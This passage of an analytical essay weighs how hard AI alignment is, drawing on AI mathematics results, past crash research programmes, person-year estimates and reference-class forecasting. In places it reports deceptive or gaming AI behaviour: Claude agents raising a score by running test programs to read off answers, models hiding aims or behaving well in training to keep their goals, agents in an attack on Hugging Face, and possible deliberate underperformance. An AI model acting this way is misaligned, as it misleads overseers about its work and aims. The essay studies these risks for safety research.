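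Less than a year later, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested AI under controlled conditions. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and whose solutions would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. A model had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. With one attempt and a $300 budget per conjecture, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, and four other models solved none.

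The researchers then let Astra make more attempts, many with larger budgets. It solved three more problems, one by disproving a conjecture from 1931. In total they spent over $220,000. Astra solved one conjecture in all six attempts, but 172 completed attempts at 56 others produced no solutions. Most of the problems seem to have been either solvable for Astra or much too hard for it, and a few more attempts rarely changed the result.

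By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many through a large release by OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). With a half-life of 100 years, mathematicians would take about 40 years to solve a quarter of such a list, and their expected total for three months would be about 0.1 of a problem. The comparison is rough, because some of the conjectures are related and one new idea could solve several, but no plausible correction would close the gap between 17 and 0.1.

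On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. An unreleased model produced them after being given about 4,000 problems, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error, and it revised 14 others, Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports.

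Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof in late November. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable, but thinks some will contain errors, possibly serious ones. Three of the 722 manuscripts have been withdrawn, but this doesn't establish an error rate of 0.4%, because mathematicians have had time to examine only a small part of the rest. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College looked at 30 manuscripts close to his field and thought seven of them relevant, and that only one had a formal proof.

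Some of these problems may never have needed a breakthrough. On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang-Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. The proof builds on techniques Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, believes ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. He sees no comparable starting point for the other half of the problem and guesses a solution is far off.

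A problem may therefore stay open for a long time because it needs more labour, a new idea, or both, and we can't tell which from its age. So far, AI's most visible successes have come from supplying labour. Adamczewski and Bloom caution that a small change to known methods can solve even a famous problem, and that experts need time to judge whether a solution contains a significant new idea.

### Problems without a checkable answer

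Mathematics is unusually favourable to AI because a computer can reject a wrong proof with very little computation, so a model can make a thousand bad attempts and still succeed with one good one. But as with verified software, people have to decide whether the formal statement matches what they meant.

This has already caused some confusion. OpenAI published a paper and a Lean proof as its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then showed that the Lean proof does not match the paper, although Hansen thinks the Lean proof solves the problem.

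A committee of five physicists accepted the Yang-Mills result on 10 November after checking that the Lean code corresponded to the problem. Its members did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, but they could accept it because Lean had checked the reasoning. An alignment researcher who received 1,147 pages arguing that a new training method was safe would have no equivalent of Lean to check the argument.

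Where no automatic check exists, people have to do the checking. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a project called First Proof, which asked AI systems for ordinary written proofs. Thirty experts had to review 39 submissions, with two or three experts on each, and the organisers would have to repeat this for every new system. Reviewing alignment research would be harder, because experts can usually agree on whether a proof is valid but often disagree on how to interpret an alignment experiment.

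Choosing the question is also difficult. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that discovering the right statement to prove is often much harder than proving it. Alignment has no full specification, so much of the work is finding the right statement. The speed-up on Erdős's problems therefore applies only to the parts of alignment that researchers can state precisely, such as a theorem about when a training method works.

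### Missing foundations

Yudkowsky thinks alignment lacks basic ideas that tinkering won't supply. In a 2018 dialogue he imagined people planning a trip to the Moon in a world that had not discovered calculus or Newton's laws. The practical ones want to build better rockets and aim at the Moon. A small group studies a cannonball fired so fast that it never comes down. Critics complain that nobody will travel by cannonball. The group agrees but replies that nobody yet knows which way to point a rocket, even one that flies exactly as its builders intend.

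In that world, engineers could spend years steadily strengthening tanks and reducing explosions without getting any closer to choosing the right course. This is the main danger in extending a trend. A falling rate of bad behaviour in chatbots measures progress on alignment only if the methods that reduced it keep working when people can no longer check the behaviour.

One weakness of the argument is that engineers who aimed at the Moon and missed would learn that their aim was off, and might discover the missing theory by studying the misses. Steam engineers improved their machines for more than a century before physicists worked out the theory of heat. Yudkowsky's answer depends on the claim that the decisive miss would be final. This is the same dispute as the one over how much of the learning from earlier attempts carries over to the first critical try.

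### The case for tinkering

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, argued in 2023 that alignment is a machine-learning problem and that researchers will probably solve it by experiment, as they have solved others in that field. He argued that nearly all progress in deep learning had come from trying things, often with crude tricks, and very little from theory. He was therefore sceptical of mathematical approaches and of abstract work such as MIRI's.

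Aschenbrenner also thought the lack of progress was almost no evidence that alignment was intractable, because so few people had tried. He estimated that there were about 300 alignment researchers, compared with perhaps 100,000 people working on machine learning. This is a fair objection to treating alignment like a conjecture that the best mathematicians have failed to prove for decades, but it doesn't show that more people would succeed. Aschenbrenner was unhappy with the leading plan, which he described as improvising and hoping, and wanted experiments aimed at the hard part, which is supervising systems more capable than people.

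Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) describes a procedure for aligning models by trial and error. The name comes from the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. Developers train a model with current methods, then audit it in several largely independent ways, such as examining its internals and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If an audit finds signs of misalignment, they look for the likely cause, go back to an earlier stage of training and try again. They keep monitoring the model after release.

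The essay predicts that this will work for AI of roughly human ability without any deep theory, and that nobody is likely to develop such a theory in time. It acknowledges that repeated attempts could select a misaligned model that the audits miss. The risk depends on how often training produces an aligned model. Suppose the audits pass every aligned model and miss 5% of misaligned ones. If 20% of attempts produce an aligned model, a model that passes has an 83% chance of being aligned (0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05)). If only 1% do, the chance is 17%.

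The same audits therefore give good assurance in an easy world and poor assurance in a hard one. Developers would have a clue about which world they were in, because they would need about four attempts on average before a model passed in the easy world and about 17 in the hard one. The essay recommends changing plans after repeated failures of the same kind. A company would be wise to set a limit on attempts beforehand, since the temptation to try once more will be strongest when a competitor is close.

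### Easy versions of hard problems

Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, argues that good results so far are compatible with pessimism about the future. He considers current models fairly well aligned, but thinks researchers have mostly met easy versions of the problems that worry him. People can still read what a model did and judge whether it was acceptable. When a model has been misaligned, its written reasoning has usually shown this. The attack on Hugging Face came later but fits this description, since investigators relied largely on the agents' written reasoning to learn their motives.

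The hard versions of the alignment problem would begin when models hide their aims well or do work too complex for people to judge. Hubinger worries most about training AI to pursue goals in the world over long periods, such as running a company. Such training would reward gathering resources and influence, and a model with its own goals might behave well during training to keep them. In early 2024 he put the chance of a catastrophic problem from such training at 20% to 25%. Late in 2025 he thought companies had done too little of it to test the prediction.

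In response to evidence, he has also lowered his estimate of the chance that training a model only to predict text would produce dangerous misalignment, from between 5% and 10% to between 1% and 5%. He thinks alignment could well be as hard as the Apollo programme on Olah's scale, though probably not as hard as P versus NP.

Hubinger's piece and *Putting up Bumpers* disagree less than their titles suggest. Both predict that current methods will work for models people can check and run into trouble with models they can't. *Putting up Bumpers* says its assumptions will probably start to fail once AI reasons much better than people. The hope is that by then AI of about human ability will be doing much of the alignment research. Hubinger supports that plan but points out that the automated researchers must themselves be aligned and may need more time than a race allows. People who have not worked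 on the hard problems also won't know what to ask for or how to judge the research.

### Two tests of automated research

Both sides' hopes therefore depend partly on whether AI can do alignment research, and two tests in 2026 had different results. In one, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents a small version of the supervision problem, in which a stronger model learns from labels produced by a weak one. The aim is to get the stronger model close to the performance it would have reached with correct labels. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in another five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

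That looks like very fast routine engineering, but the agents were working to raise a score. Some found ways to raise it without solving the problem, such as running test programs to read off the right answers. Anthropic tried the agents' best method on one of its production models and found no statistically significant improvement.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents on work without such a score. It gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished papers and had the original authors judge the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both pieces of work.

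Two case studies can't establish how often agents fail at open-ended research, and authors may judge work that competes with their own too harshly. Still, the difference between the tests matches the pattern in mathematics, where AI does best when it can find out that an attempt has failed without relying on human judgment. Researchers could test whether the score makes the difference by giving the same agents the same alignment question with and without a score, then asking experts to judge both results without knowing which is which. If the work done without a score were nearly as good, that would be more reason to expect the speed-up in mathematics to extend to alignment.

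## Crash research programmes with a deadline

Governments have sometimes tried to speed up research by giving it a large budget and a deadline. The Manhattan Project produced an atomic bomb this way and Apollo put people on the Moon, so people who want alignment solved soon often propose something similar. Other programmes with deadlines are still unfinished decades later.

| Programme | Start | Deadline | Cost in 2025 dollars | Peak share of national output | Result |
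|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 1942 | 1944, in the first plan | $33 billion | 0.4% | Bomb tested in July 1945 |
| Apollo | 1961 | End of 1969 | $150–310 billion | 0.4% | Landing in July 1969 |
| Operation Warp Speed | May 2020 | January 2021 | Over $35 billion | 0.06% (2020) | First doses in December 2020, production target missed |
| War on cancer | 1971 | 1976 | $12 billion pledged for three years | 0.04% | No general cure, but death rate falling since 1991 |
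| HIV vaccine | 1984 | Ready for testing by 1986 | Over $15 billion | Under 0.01% | First trial in 1987, no vaccine in use by 2025 |
| Fifth Generation computers (Japan) | 1982 | 1992 | About $1 billion | Under 0.01% | Working machines that few people wanted |
| Controlled fusion (US) | 1950s | Demonstration plant by 2000 | Tens of billions | About 0.01% | No plant supplying a grid |

The shares for the Manhattan Project and Apollo come from the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009). The others are rough estimates from dividing a year's spending by the country's output. Apollo's total cost is also uncertain. The Service puts it at $98 billion in 2008 dollars, or about $150 billion today, while the Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* gives $309 billion because it counts more overheads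 and uses an index of aerospace prices.

Three factors might explain why some programmes succeeded: whether someone had already shown that the principle worked, whether people could recognise success, and whether the programme could pay for several approaches at once.

### Manhattan and Apollo

Arthur Upton ran the US National Cancer Institute in the late 1970s, and people often asked him why the war on cancer was going more slowly than the Manhattan Project or Apollo. In Cancer History Project's *The Impact of the National Cancer Act* (1991), he recalls answering that those two were essentially engineering efforts. Their science was advanced enough for managers to plan and schedule the work in detail, he said, but cancer researchers could not yet say what research they would need.

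Congress funded Apollo after the Soviet Union had put a man in space. The Manhattan Project was more of a gamble. President Roosevelt gave it tentative approval in January 1942, before anyone had produced a chain reaction, and final approval in December, the month Fermi's reactor first ran. The managers did not know which bomb fuel they could make in quantity, enriched uranium or plutonium, so they built plants for both, and both worked.

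The first estimate for the Manhattan Project was about $148 million, with the work finished by 1944. It cost $2.2 billion, about 15 times as much, and tested its first bomb two months after Germany, the rival it was meant to beat, had surrendered. The delay did no harm in that race because Germany was nowhere near building a bomb, but a year's delay in an alignment project might be harmful.

The Congressional Research Service contrasts the Manhattan Project and Apollo with American energy research after the 1973 oil embargo. People generally consider the energy research less successful, though from 1975 to 1980 the government spent about $7 billion a year on it in 2008 dollars, as much as Apollo's yearly average. The government wanted energy that was cheap, clean and from varied sources, and these aims sometimes conflicted. Private companies also had to want the results, whereas the government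 itself was the customer for the bomb and the Moon rocket.

A crash programme needs money as well as a clear goal and a proven principle. NASA's Artemis programme aims to land people on the Moon again, over 50 years after Apollo did, but it had not done so by March 2026, more than eight years after it began. Dreier (2026), in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, estimates that Apollo cost about $290 billion in 2025 dollars up to its first landing, and expects Artemis to have spent roughly $105 billion by its own first landing.

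### Operation Warp Speed

The US government announced Operation Warp Speed on 15 May 2020, aiming to produce 300 million doses of COVID-19 vaccine, with the first available by January 2021. According to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by Congress's auditors, the programme supported six vaccines, two on each of three "platforms", or general methods of provoking an immune response. Licensed vaccines already used one platform. The two newer ones included messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for the body's cells to make a piece of the virus.

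Vaccine makers normally wait for good results from one step before paying for the next, because the later steps are expensive. The government took on some of this financial risk. Companies started large-scale manufacturing while trials were still running, combined or overlapped trial phases, and reused data from other vaccines on the same platform. They all still tested for safety in a small group before starting large trials.

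The vaccine trials gave clear results. In the trial of Pfizer and BioNTech's mRNA vaccine, 162 people who had received a placebo fell ill with COVID-19, compared with 8 in a vaccinated group of about the same size. The vaccine prevented about 95% of cases, and Moderna's mRNA vaccine did about as well. Vaccination began in the United States on 14 December 2020, less than a year after scientists had sequenced the virus. Production fell short, however, and by the end of January the companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a fifth of the target. Rappler, citing a draft of a later audit, reports that the programme went on to invest more than $30 billion.

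About a third of vaccine programmes that enter trials reach approval. If the six candidates had been independent, the chance of at least one succeeding would have been 1 − (2/3)⁶, or 91%. But all six targeted the spike protein, which the virus uses to enter cells. If that had been the wrong target, all six would probably have failed.

Researchers had good reasons to choose the spike protein, but those reasons took decades to acquire. Lalani, Nagar and colleagues (2023), in *US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines*, traced four inventions behind the mRNA vaccines:

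- Lipid nanoparticles, the fatty particles that carry mRNA into cells, grew out of discoveries in the 1960s.
- Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman found a way to make mRNA that did not cause severe inflammation. They succeeded in 2005, after more than a decade of work.
- Research on a failed 1966 vaccine against another virus led to the discovery, in 2013, that the best target is the protein's shape before it fuses with a cell. Scientists had worked out that shape for the COVID-19 virus within weeks of the pandemic's start.
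- Researchers first tested an mRNA vaccine in mice in 1993 and in people in 2013, against rabies.

For much of this time mRNA was unfashionable. *mRNA vaccines in disease prevention and treatment* explains that investment was limited because the molecule was unstable, hard to deliver and liable to provoke the immune system. Lalani and colleagues found that the US government spent $337 million on research directly related to mRNA vaccines from 1985 to 2019. That is about 1% of the $31.9 billion it had spent on the vaccines by March 2022, most of which bought doses. The $337 million excludes other countries' spending and grants that were only indirectly related.

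Warp Speed's year was only the last stage of the work on mRNA vaccines. The first mRNA vaccine for people was authorised 27 years after the first one in mice. The earlier work also helped some companies move faster than others. Okuyama (2022), in *Nurturing Deep Tech to Solve Social Problems*, compared BioNTech and Moderna with a Japanese company that failed to develop an mRNA vaccine quickly, and concluded that the first two had benefited from years of research and trials on other diseases.

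### Programmes that missed their dates

In 1971 President Nixon called for the same "concentrated effort that split the atom and took man to the moon" to conquer cancer, according to Memorial Sloan Kettering's *Mission Possible?*. Accounts differ on who promised a cure by 1976. History News Network's *The "War on Cancer" at 50* says Nixon did, while The Cancer Letter's *A document in perspective* attributes the promise to the programme's most optimistic boosters. Vincent DeVita, who later directed the National Cancer Institute, remembered a cure by 1976 as a hope of lay advocates that everyone knew was too optimistic.

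People also disagreed about whether the programme was working. In 1975 its director reported that more patients were surviving for several years after treatment or diagnosis. Otis Brawley, a cancer specialist who commented on that report in The Cancer Letter, says people still misuse such figures to claim progress. Suppose a woman has a cancer that will kill her at 70. If doctors diagnose it from symptoms when she is 67, she survives for three years. If a scan finds it when she is 63, she survives for seven years and improves the five-year survival rate, but she still dies at 70.

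Death rates avoid this problem, but they change slowly. Federal spending on cancer research rose from $500 million in 1972 to $6.5 billion in 2021 (Brawley and Goldberg, *The 50 years' war*, 2021). The US death rate from cancer did not peak until 1991, and had fallen by 34% by 2023 (American Cancer Society, 2026).

Margaret Heckler, the US health secretary, announced in April 1984 that scientists had found the virus that causes AIDS. She hoped to have a vaccine "ready for testing in approximately two years", according to Scientific American's *25 Years Later*. People often remember her as promising the vaccine itself within two years, and the Office of NIH History's *In Their Own Words* describes her hope that way. The first trial began in 1987, according to Healio's *Study participants, investigators commended for advancing HIV vaccine research* (2018), so her estimate for testing was only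 about a year out. But nobody foresaw how the trials would go. By 2018 only one major trial had shown any progress, GBH's *Why an imperfect HIV vaccine could be better than none at all* (2018) reports, and in December 2025 Abboud (2025), in *Fierce optimism despite challenging circumstances*, was still waiting for a vaccine that anyone could use.

The early optimism about an HIV vaccine was reasonable. INDY Week, a North Carolina newspaper, reports that some of the first researchers copied an approach that had worked against hepatitis B. Their vaccine looked promising against strains grown in the laboratory but not against those circulating among people. HIV mutates often, and researchers have no model of immunity to work from. With measles, by contrast, survivors are usually immune afterwards, which shows what a vaccine has to achieve, according to the website History of Vaccines. Yearly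 spending on HIV vaccine research rose from $186 million in 1997 to $759 million in 2005, Scientific American reports, without producing a vaccine.

Japan's Fifth Generation project began in 1982 with ten years to build computers that could reason and hold a conversation. Its researchers committed to logic programming, in which a program consists of facts and rules, and designed and built special hardware to run it. But ordinary computers improved so quickly that few people had a reason to buy the hardware, and the project never produced a computer that could hold a conversation.

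Fusion missed its target dates partly for lack of money. A 1980 US law called for a demonstration power plant by the end of the century, but Congress never provided the budget the law envisaged. In December 2022 a laser experiment in California delivered 2.05 megajoules to its fuel and released 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy, but running the laser took about 300 megajoules.

### How well the questions sort the table

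| Programme | Principle already demonstrated? | Success easy to recognise? | Several approaches funded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| Apollo | Yes | Yes | Few after 1962 |
| Operation Warp Speed | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| War on cancer | For a few cancers | No | Yes |
| HIV vaccine | It seemed so in 1984 | Yes | Yes |
| Fifth Generation | No | No | Few |
| Controlled fusion | Only in bombs | Yes | Yes |

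The three successes differ from the rest only in the answers about the principle. All three were easy to recognise as successes, but a working HIV vaccine or fusion plant would be too. Funding several approaches seems to matter least, since cancer researchers pursued many and NASA settled in 1962 on a single way of reaching the Moon.

If three of the seven programmes had some feature by chance, those three would be the three successes one time in 35. A match like that would be fairly good evidence if the feature had been named in advance, but anyone filling in this table already knows what happened, and several of the answers are debatable. An expert in 1984 might well have said that the principle of an HIV vaccine was established, which would have broken the pattern. The table also covers only a handful of programmes, chosen because they are famous for succeeding spectacularly or failing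 embarrassingly, so it can't prove a rule.

Funding is a rival explanation, because at their peaks the Manhattan Project and Apollo took about ten times the share of economic output that the war on cancer did. But Warp Speed's share in 2020 was not much higher than the war on cancer's, and was lower than energy research's peak of 0.1%.

### A crash programme for alignment

Alignment looks more like the HIV vaccine in 1984 than like Apollo in 1961, because the basic method is still unproven. Current methods work fairly well when people can check a model's work, but nobody has shown that they work when people can't. Success would also be hard to recognise, since a model that was hiding its aims could pass the same tests as an aligned one. Funding several approaches at once would be easier than it was for the Manhattan Project, because most alignment experiments cost far less than a plutonium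 plant. But those approaches might all depend on the same wrong assumption, as the six Covid vaccines in Operation Warp Speed could have.

In 2023 the economist Samuel Hammond argued in Politico for a Manhattan Project for AI safety, which would bring the leading companies together to share their plans and agree on safety measures. That July OpenAI started something close to a crash programme. It gave its Superalignment team four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence, and promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured so far. The team's two leaders left in May 2024 and OpenAI disbanded the team. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, said that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, so the episode is weak evidence of what a well-supplied programme could do.

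Public funding for alignment research has been modest. In July 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a research fund that began with £15 million. If the United States spent the same share of GDP on alignment as it spent on Apollo at the programme's peak, it would spend about $120 billion a year.

Supporters can repeat Aschenbrenner's point that slow progress means little when so few people have tried, and add that programmes that missed their deadlines still produced useful knowledge. According to DeVita, the National Cancer Institute paid for half of all molecular biology research in the United States in the 1980s. Lalani and colleagues cite an estimate that HIV vaccine research cost $15 billion, and report that this work informed the coronavirus vaccines.

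Yudkowsky objected in 2022 that nobody could get good alignment work by paying millions of dollars to brilliant mathematicians from other fields. He argued that they are used to fields where it soon becomes clear whether a result is good, and that neither they nor their funders could tell good alignment research from bad. Upton's experience with cancer research supports this to a degree, since his institute couldn't schedule discoveries. But it could fund basic research without knowing what it would find, and much of that research proved valuable. Yudkowsky's objection therefore seems stronger against setting a deadline than against funding the research.

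An alignment programme would also depend on customers to adopt its results, as the energy programme did. A government could pay for a method of aligning AI, but companies would have to adopt it, and they might not if it slowed them down.

The success of a crash programme depends heavily on how far extra effort speeds up discovery. The record of famous conjectures suggests a chance of about 7% of finding one missing idea within ten years. If ten times the effort multiplied the yearly chance by ten, the ten-year chance would rise to 50%. If the same effort only doubled the yearly chance, perhaps because newcomers mostly repeated one another's work, the ten-year chance would be 13%.

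### Moving the deadline

Doubling the time available from 10 to 20 years would also raise the chance to 13%. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower AI development in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies let in outside evaluators and coordinate on the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to pace development. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI.

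AI developers set much of their own deadline, whereas the scientists working on COVID-19 vaccines could not postpone theirs. But a company or country that slows down alone may fall behind. Governments could also bring the deadline closer. In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence, which is different from a project to align it.

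How much the extra time would help depends on what researchers could study in the meantime. The inventors of mRNA vaccines made much of their progress with cells and mice, and alignment researchers may have just as much to learn from existing models. If the hardest problems appear only in stronger models, a long pause now would be like spending another ten years on hepatitis B before anyone had encountered HIV. In that case, developers would do better to save most of the delay for later and use it to study each stronger model before building the next.

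## Combining the records into an estimate

How much a delay would help depends on how much alignment work is left and how likely the result is to hold the first time it has to. The first is an amount of effort and the second is a probability, so they can't be averaged. A small amount of work in one field also doesn't support a low failure rate taken from another. For example, even if alignment is as manageable as building steam engines was, that is no reason to expect it to fail as rarely as modern jets do.

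### Counting the work

*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses person-years to compare alignment with three other problems. A person-year is one year of full-time work by one person.

| Problem | Person-years | Period | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam-engine safety | 15,000–30,000 | About 200 years | Safety work only, to about 1900 |
| Rocketry through Apollo | 3.3–3.7 million | 69 years | All the engineering |
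| P versus NP | 3,000–6,000 | 55 years | Work so far, unsolved |
| Alignment | 3,600–27,000 | 25 years | Work so far, unfinished |

These estimates are rough, and language models made most of them. For example, the essay's steam-engine total includes 10,000 to 20,000 person-years for boiler inspectors, based on 500 to 1,500 inspectors working for 45 years. Multiplying those numbers gives 22,500 to 67,500 person-years, which would raise the total to between about 25,000 and 77,000.

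The models also disagreed about alignment. Two estimates by Claude were 4,500 to 12,000 and 5,300 to 8,700 person-years, while two by ChatGPT were 9,000 to 23,000 and 12,000 to 26,000. The essay's author couldn't find a clear reason for the difference and wondered whether one model was deliberately answering badly. He combined the lowest and highest figures from all his estimates and added a little for research into how models learn. The geometric midpoint of the resulting range is about 10,000 person-years.

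To estimate the total work from the work done so far, he needed the share that is finished. His gut feeling is about 10%, or perhaps 20% if we leave out laborious, detailed work that AI might soon do. If 10,000 person-years is 10% of the job, the whole job takes 100,000, with a full range of 36,000 to 270,000. This agrees with his conclusion that alignment is probably more work than steam-engine safety and less than Apollo. But the conclusion depends heavily on the 10% guess. If the true share were 0.3%, the job would take about 3.3 million person-years, as much as Apollo. Nobody can measure the share because nobody knows what finished alignment work looks like.

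He also compares how far each field had got after a similar amount of work. Steam-engine safety reached 10,000 person-years of work in the 1880s, when engineers were nearly done. Rocketry reached it around 1950, when American teams had test-fired captured German missiles and a Moon landing still seemed decades away. He judges that alignment is less advanced than steam-engine safety was at that point and more advanced than rocketry was. One of his reasons is that investors are betting heavily that companies can build human-level AI and control it. Those bets seem to be better evidence that companies will build it than that they will control it.

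The comparison needs two corrections. The steam-engine figure covers only safety work, while the rocketry figure covers all work, so comparing them overstates the gap. A reader also pointed out that researchers now get more done in a year than they did in the 1800s. The author replied that his 10% comes mostly from recent progress and already allows for this. That answers the objection for a forecast of the remaining work, but not for the comparison with steam engines. If a modern person-year produces as much as three Victorian ones, 100,000 modern person-years are equivalent to 300,000 Victorian person-years.

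Converting effort into calendar time requires the field's growth rate, which has been roughly 20% a year. If that continues, in five years researchers will have done about 2.5 times as much work in total as they have so far. If 10% of the work needed is done now, 25% would be done by then, or about 40% if growth rose to 50% a year immediately. Researchers would finish in about 13 years at 20% growth and seven and a half at 50%. These estimates assume that newcomers are as productive as current researchers and that no step has to wait for another.

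### What Olah's labels measure

The essay was an attempt to place alignment on a chart by Chris Olah. The chart shows how different groups distribute their beliefs across five labels: trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P versus NP and impossible. Readers disagree about what the labels measure.

One reader took them to mean total effort and suggested relabelling the axis in person-hours. The essay's figures don't fit that reading. Its author guesses that P versus NP will take 6,000 to 60,000 person-years in all, about as much as steam-engine safety and far less than Apollo, so a scale of effort would put it near the steam engine. He concludes that beyond Apollo the scale measures how much a problem depends on a new way of thinking, which governments can't get simply by adding money and staff.

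In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger uses labels such as "steam engine" to classify kinds of problem, and puts easily detected faults at the steam-engine level. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* ranks difficulty by how advanced a technique has to be to work. A stronger model may need a more advanced technique, so developers have to keep their best techniques ahead of what the newest model requires.

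A fourth reading concerns the chance of success on the first critical try. Dickens (2026), in *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, gives an off-the-cuff estimate of a 10% chance of extinction from misaligned AI even if alignment is easy and the methods carry over to superintelligence. Two people who both compare alignment to the steam engine may therefore disagree widely about how hard it is, so it helps to ask each of them for a number and its unit.

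### A first attempt, worked through

The launch records give two base rates for failure on an early flight. It was about 10% for new rockets from experienced American developers, and 45% on the maiden flights of all new orbital rockets since 2010. If w is the weight on the second group, the combined estimate is:

p = w × 45% + (1 − w) × 10%

| Weight on all new rockets | Estimated chance of failure |
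|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 25% | 19% |
| 50% | 28% |
| 75% | 36% |
| 100% | 45% |

AI companies resemble the experienced developers because they have trained many earlier models, but they also resemble the newcomers because they have never aligned anything far more capable than themselves. It would be reasonable to give the experienced developers' record any weight from 25% to 75%, and the estimated risk at one end of that range is nearly twice the risk at the other.

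Choosing a different field can change the estimate even more. About 42% to 45% of drugs entering Phase III fail, and 48% of the cryptographic designs from 2017 had failed within six years. Those rates are close to the upper launch figure. But about 90% of drugs entering Phase I fail to reach approval, and averaging that rate equally with the 28% launch estimate gives 59%. Refining the launch weights would not have revealed this uncertainty.

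Averaging makes sense when the classes give competing estimates of the same probability. If alignment has to meet two separate requirements, the chances of meeting each should be multiplied instead. Suppose a system must first work as intended, with a 28% chance of failure, and then withstand attackers, with a 48% chance of failure. If the two outcomes are independent, the chance of success at both is 0.72 × 0.52, or about 37%. If the same flaw could cause both failures, multiplying these figures would count some failures twice.

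The launch estimate would still need correcting for a possible adversary and for failures that leave no second try.

### Reference class tennis

People were arguing about the choice of reference class long before modern language models existed. In the mailing-list discussion *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Yudkowsky (2005) said that no past situation was similar enough to give an outside view of when AI would arrive, and that people tend to choose analogies after deciding what the answer should be. Hanson (2005) replied that useful comparisons don't require such close similarity. He suggested looking at past cases in which someone had predicted an event supposedly unlike anything before it.

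Yudkowsky (2010), in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, called the resulting exchanges "reference class tennis". He gave three classes for the arrival of AI that could improve itself:

- A reader put it among predictions of a new world, good or evil, which had supposedly never come true.
- Hanson put it among past jumps in the rate of growth, such as farming and industry. From these he predicted an economy that doubles every week or two.
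- Yudkowsky said that if he had to play, he would choose the origin of life and the start of human design. From these he would conclude that anyone who expects things to go on much as before will look far too cautious.

Whatever happens, someone will be able to say afterwards that it resembled their class all along.

Yudkowsky accepted the outside view for cases such as homework. In one experiment, Japanese students expected to finish essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, which was also when they said they had finished similar work in the past. The essays were so alike that there was little reason to listen to a student's explanation of why this time would be different. He objected to people invoking the outside view to end an argument about AI, where the past cases differ from the new one much more than one essay differs from another.

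Hanson answered that he had never tried to end the argument, since he had discussed Yudkowsky's views at length. He thought the inside and outside views were ends of a continuum, and that the real question was how well each side's concepts had worked before. Another reader pointed out that someone can expect a kind of evidence to be weak without refusing to hear it. Yudkowsky preferred to reason about causes and make only vague predictions, and a critic asked whether this had ever done better than chance.

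That challenge is fair because a poor reference class might still predict better than a plausible story. But Yudkowsky's complaint about the choice of class also seems right. Moving from a class with a 10% failure rate to one with a 90% rate multiplies the odds of failure by 81, and few experiments on alignment could justify a change that large.

The usual sign of reference class tennis is that each person's class supports what they already thought. People can guard against this by deciding which features matter before looking at the numbers. They can also ask an optimist who cites aviation whether it would still seem like the right comparison if one in ten jet flights crashed.

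### Remembered cases and shared errors

People can also go wrong by counting only the cases they remember. Suppose 30 of 100 first attempts fail, and people remember nine in ten of the failures but only one in ten of the successes. They will remember 27 failures and 7 successes, and conclude that 79% of first attempts fail. A list of famous triumphs, such as Trinity and the Webb telescope, has the opposite bias. A list is likely to be biased if every case on it has a well-known story and nobody can say how it was compiled. A launch log is better because it includes the routine flights.

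A third mistake is to treat overlapping classes as independent evidence. An experienced American company's new rocket could appear in both launch records, so the two records may partly count the same flights. Records from different fields may not be independent either. Rockets, late-stage drugs and cryptographic designs all have failure rates near 45% on some counts, but in all three fields people could try again after a failure. If that makes one of these records a poor guide to alignment, it makes all three poor guides, so their similar rates are not three separate confirmations.

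We can put a rough number on the difference. Suppose each of n estimates has a typical error of s, and the errors have a correlation of r. The typical error of their average is:

s × √((1 + (n − 1) × r) / n)

If three estimates each have an error of 15 percentage points, their average has an error of about 9 points when the errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average still has an error of 14 points, so the second and third fields have added almost nothing. If a single objection would require the same correction to every estimate, that is a sign that the errors have been wrongly treated as independent.

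### Analogies that pass as outside views

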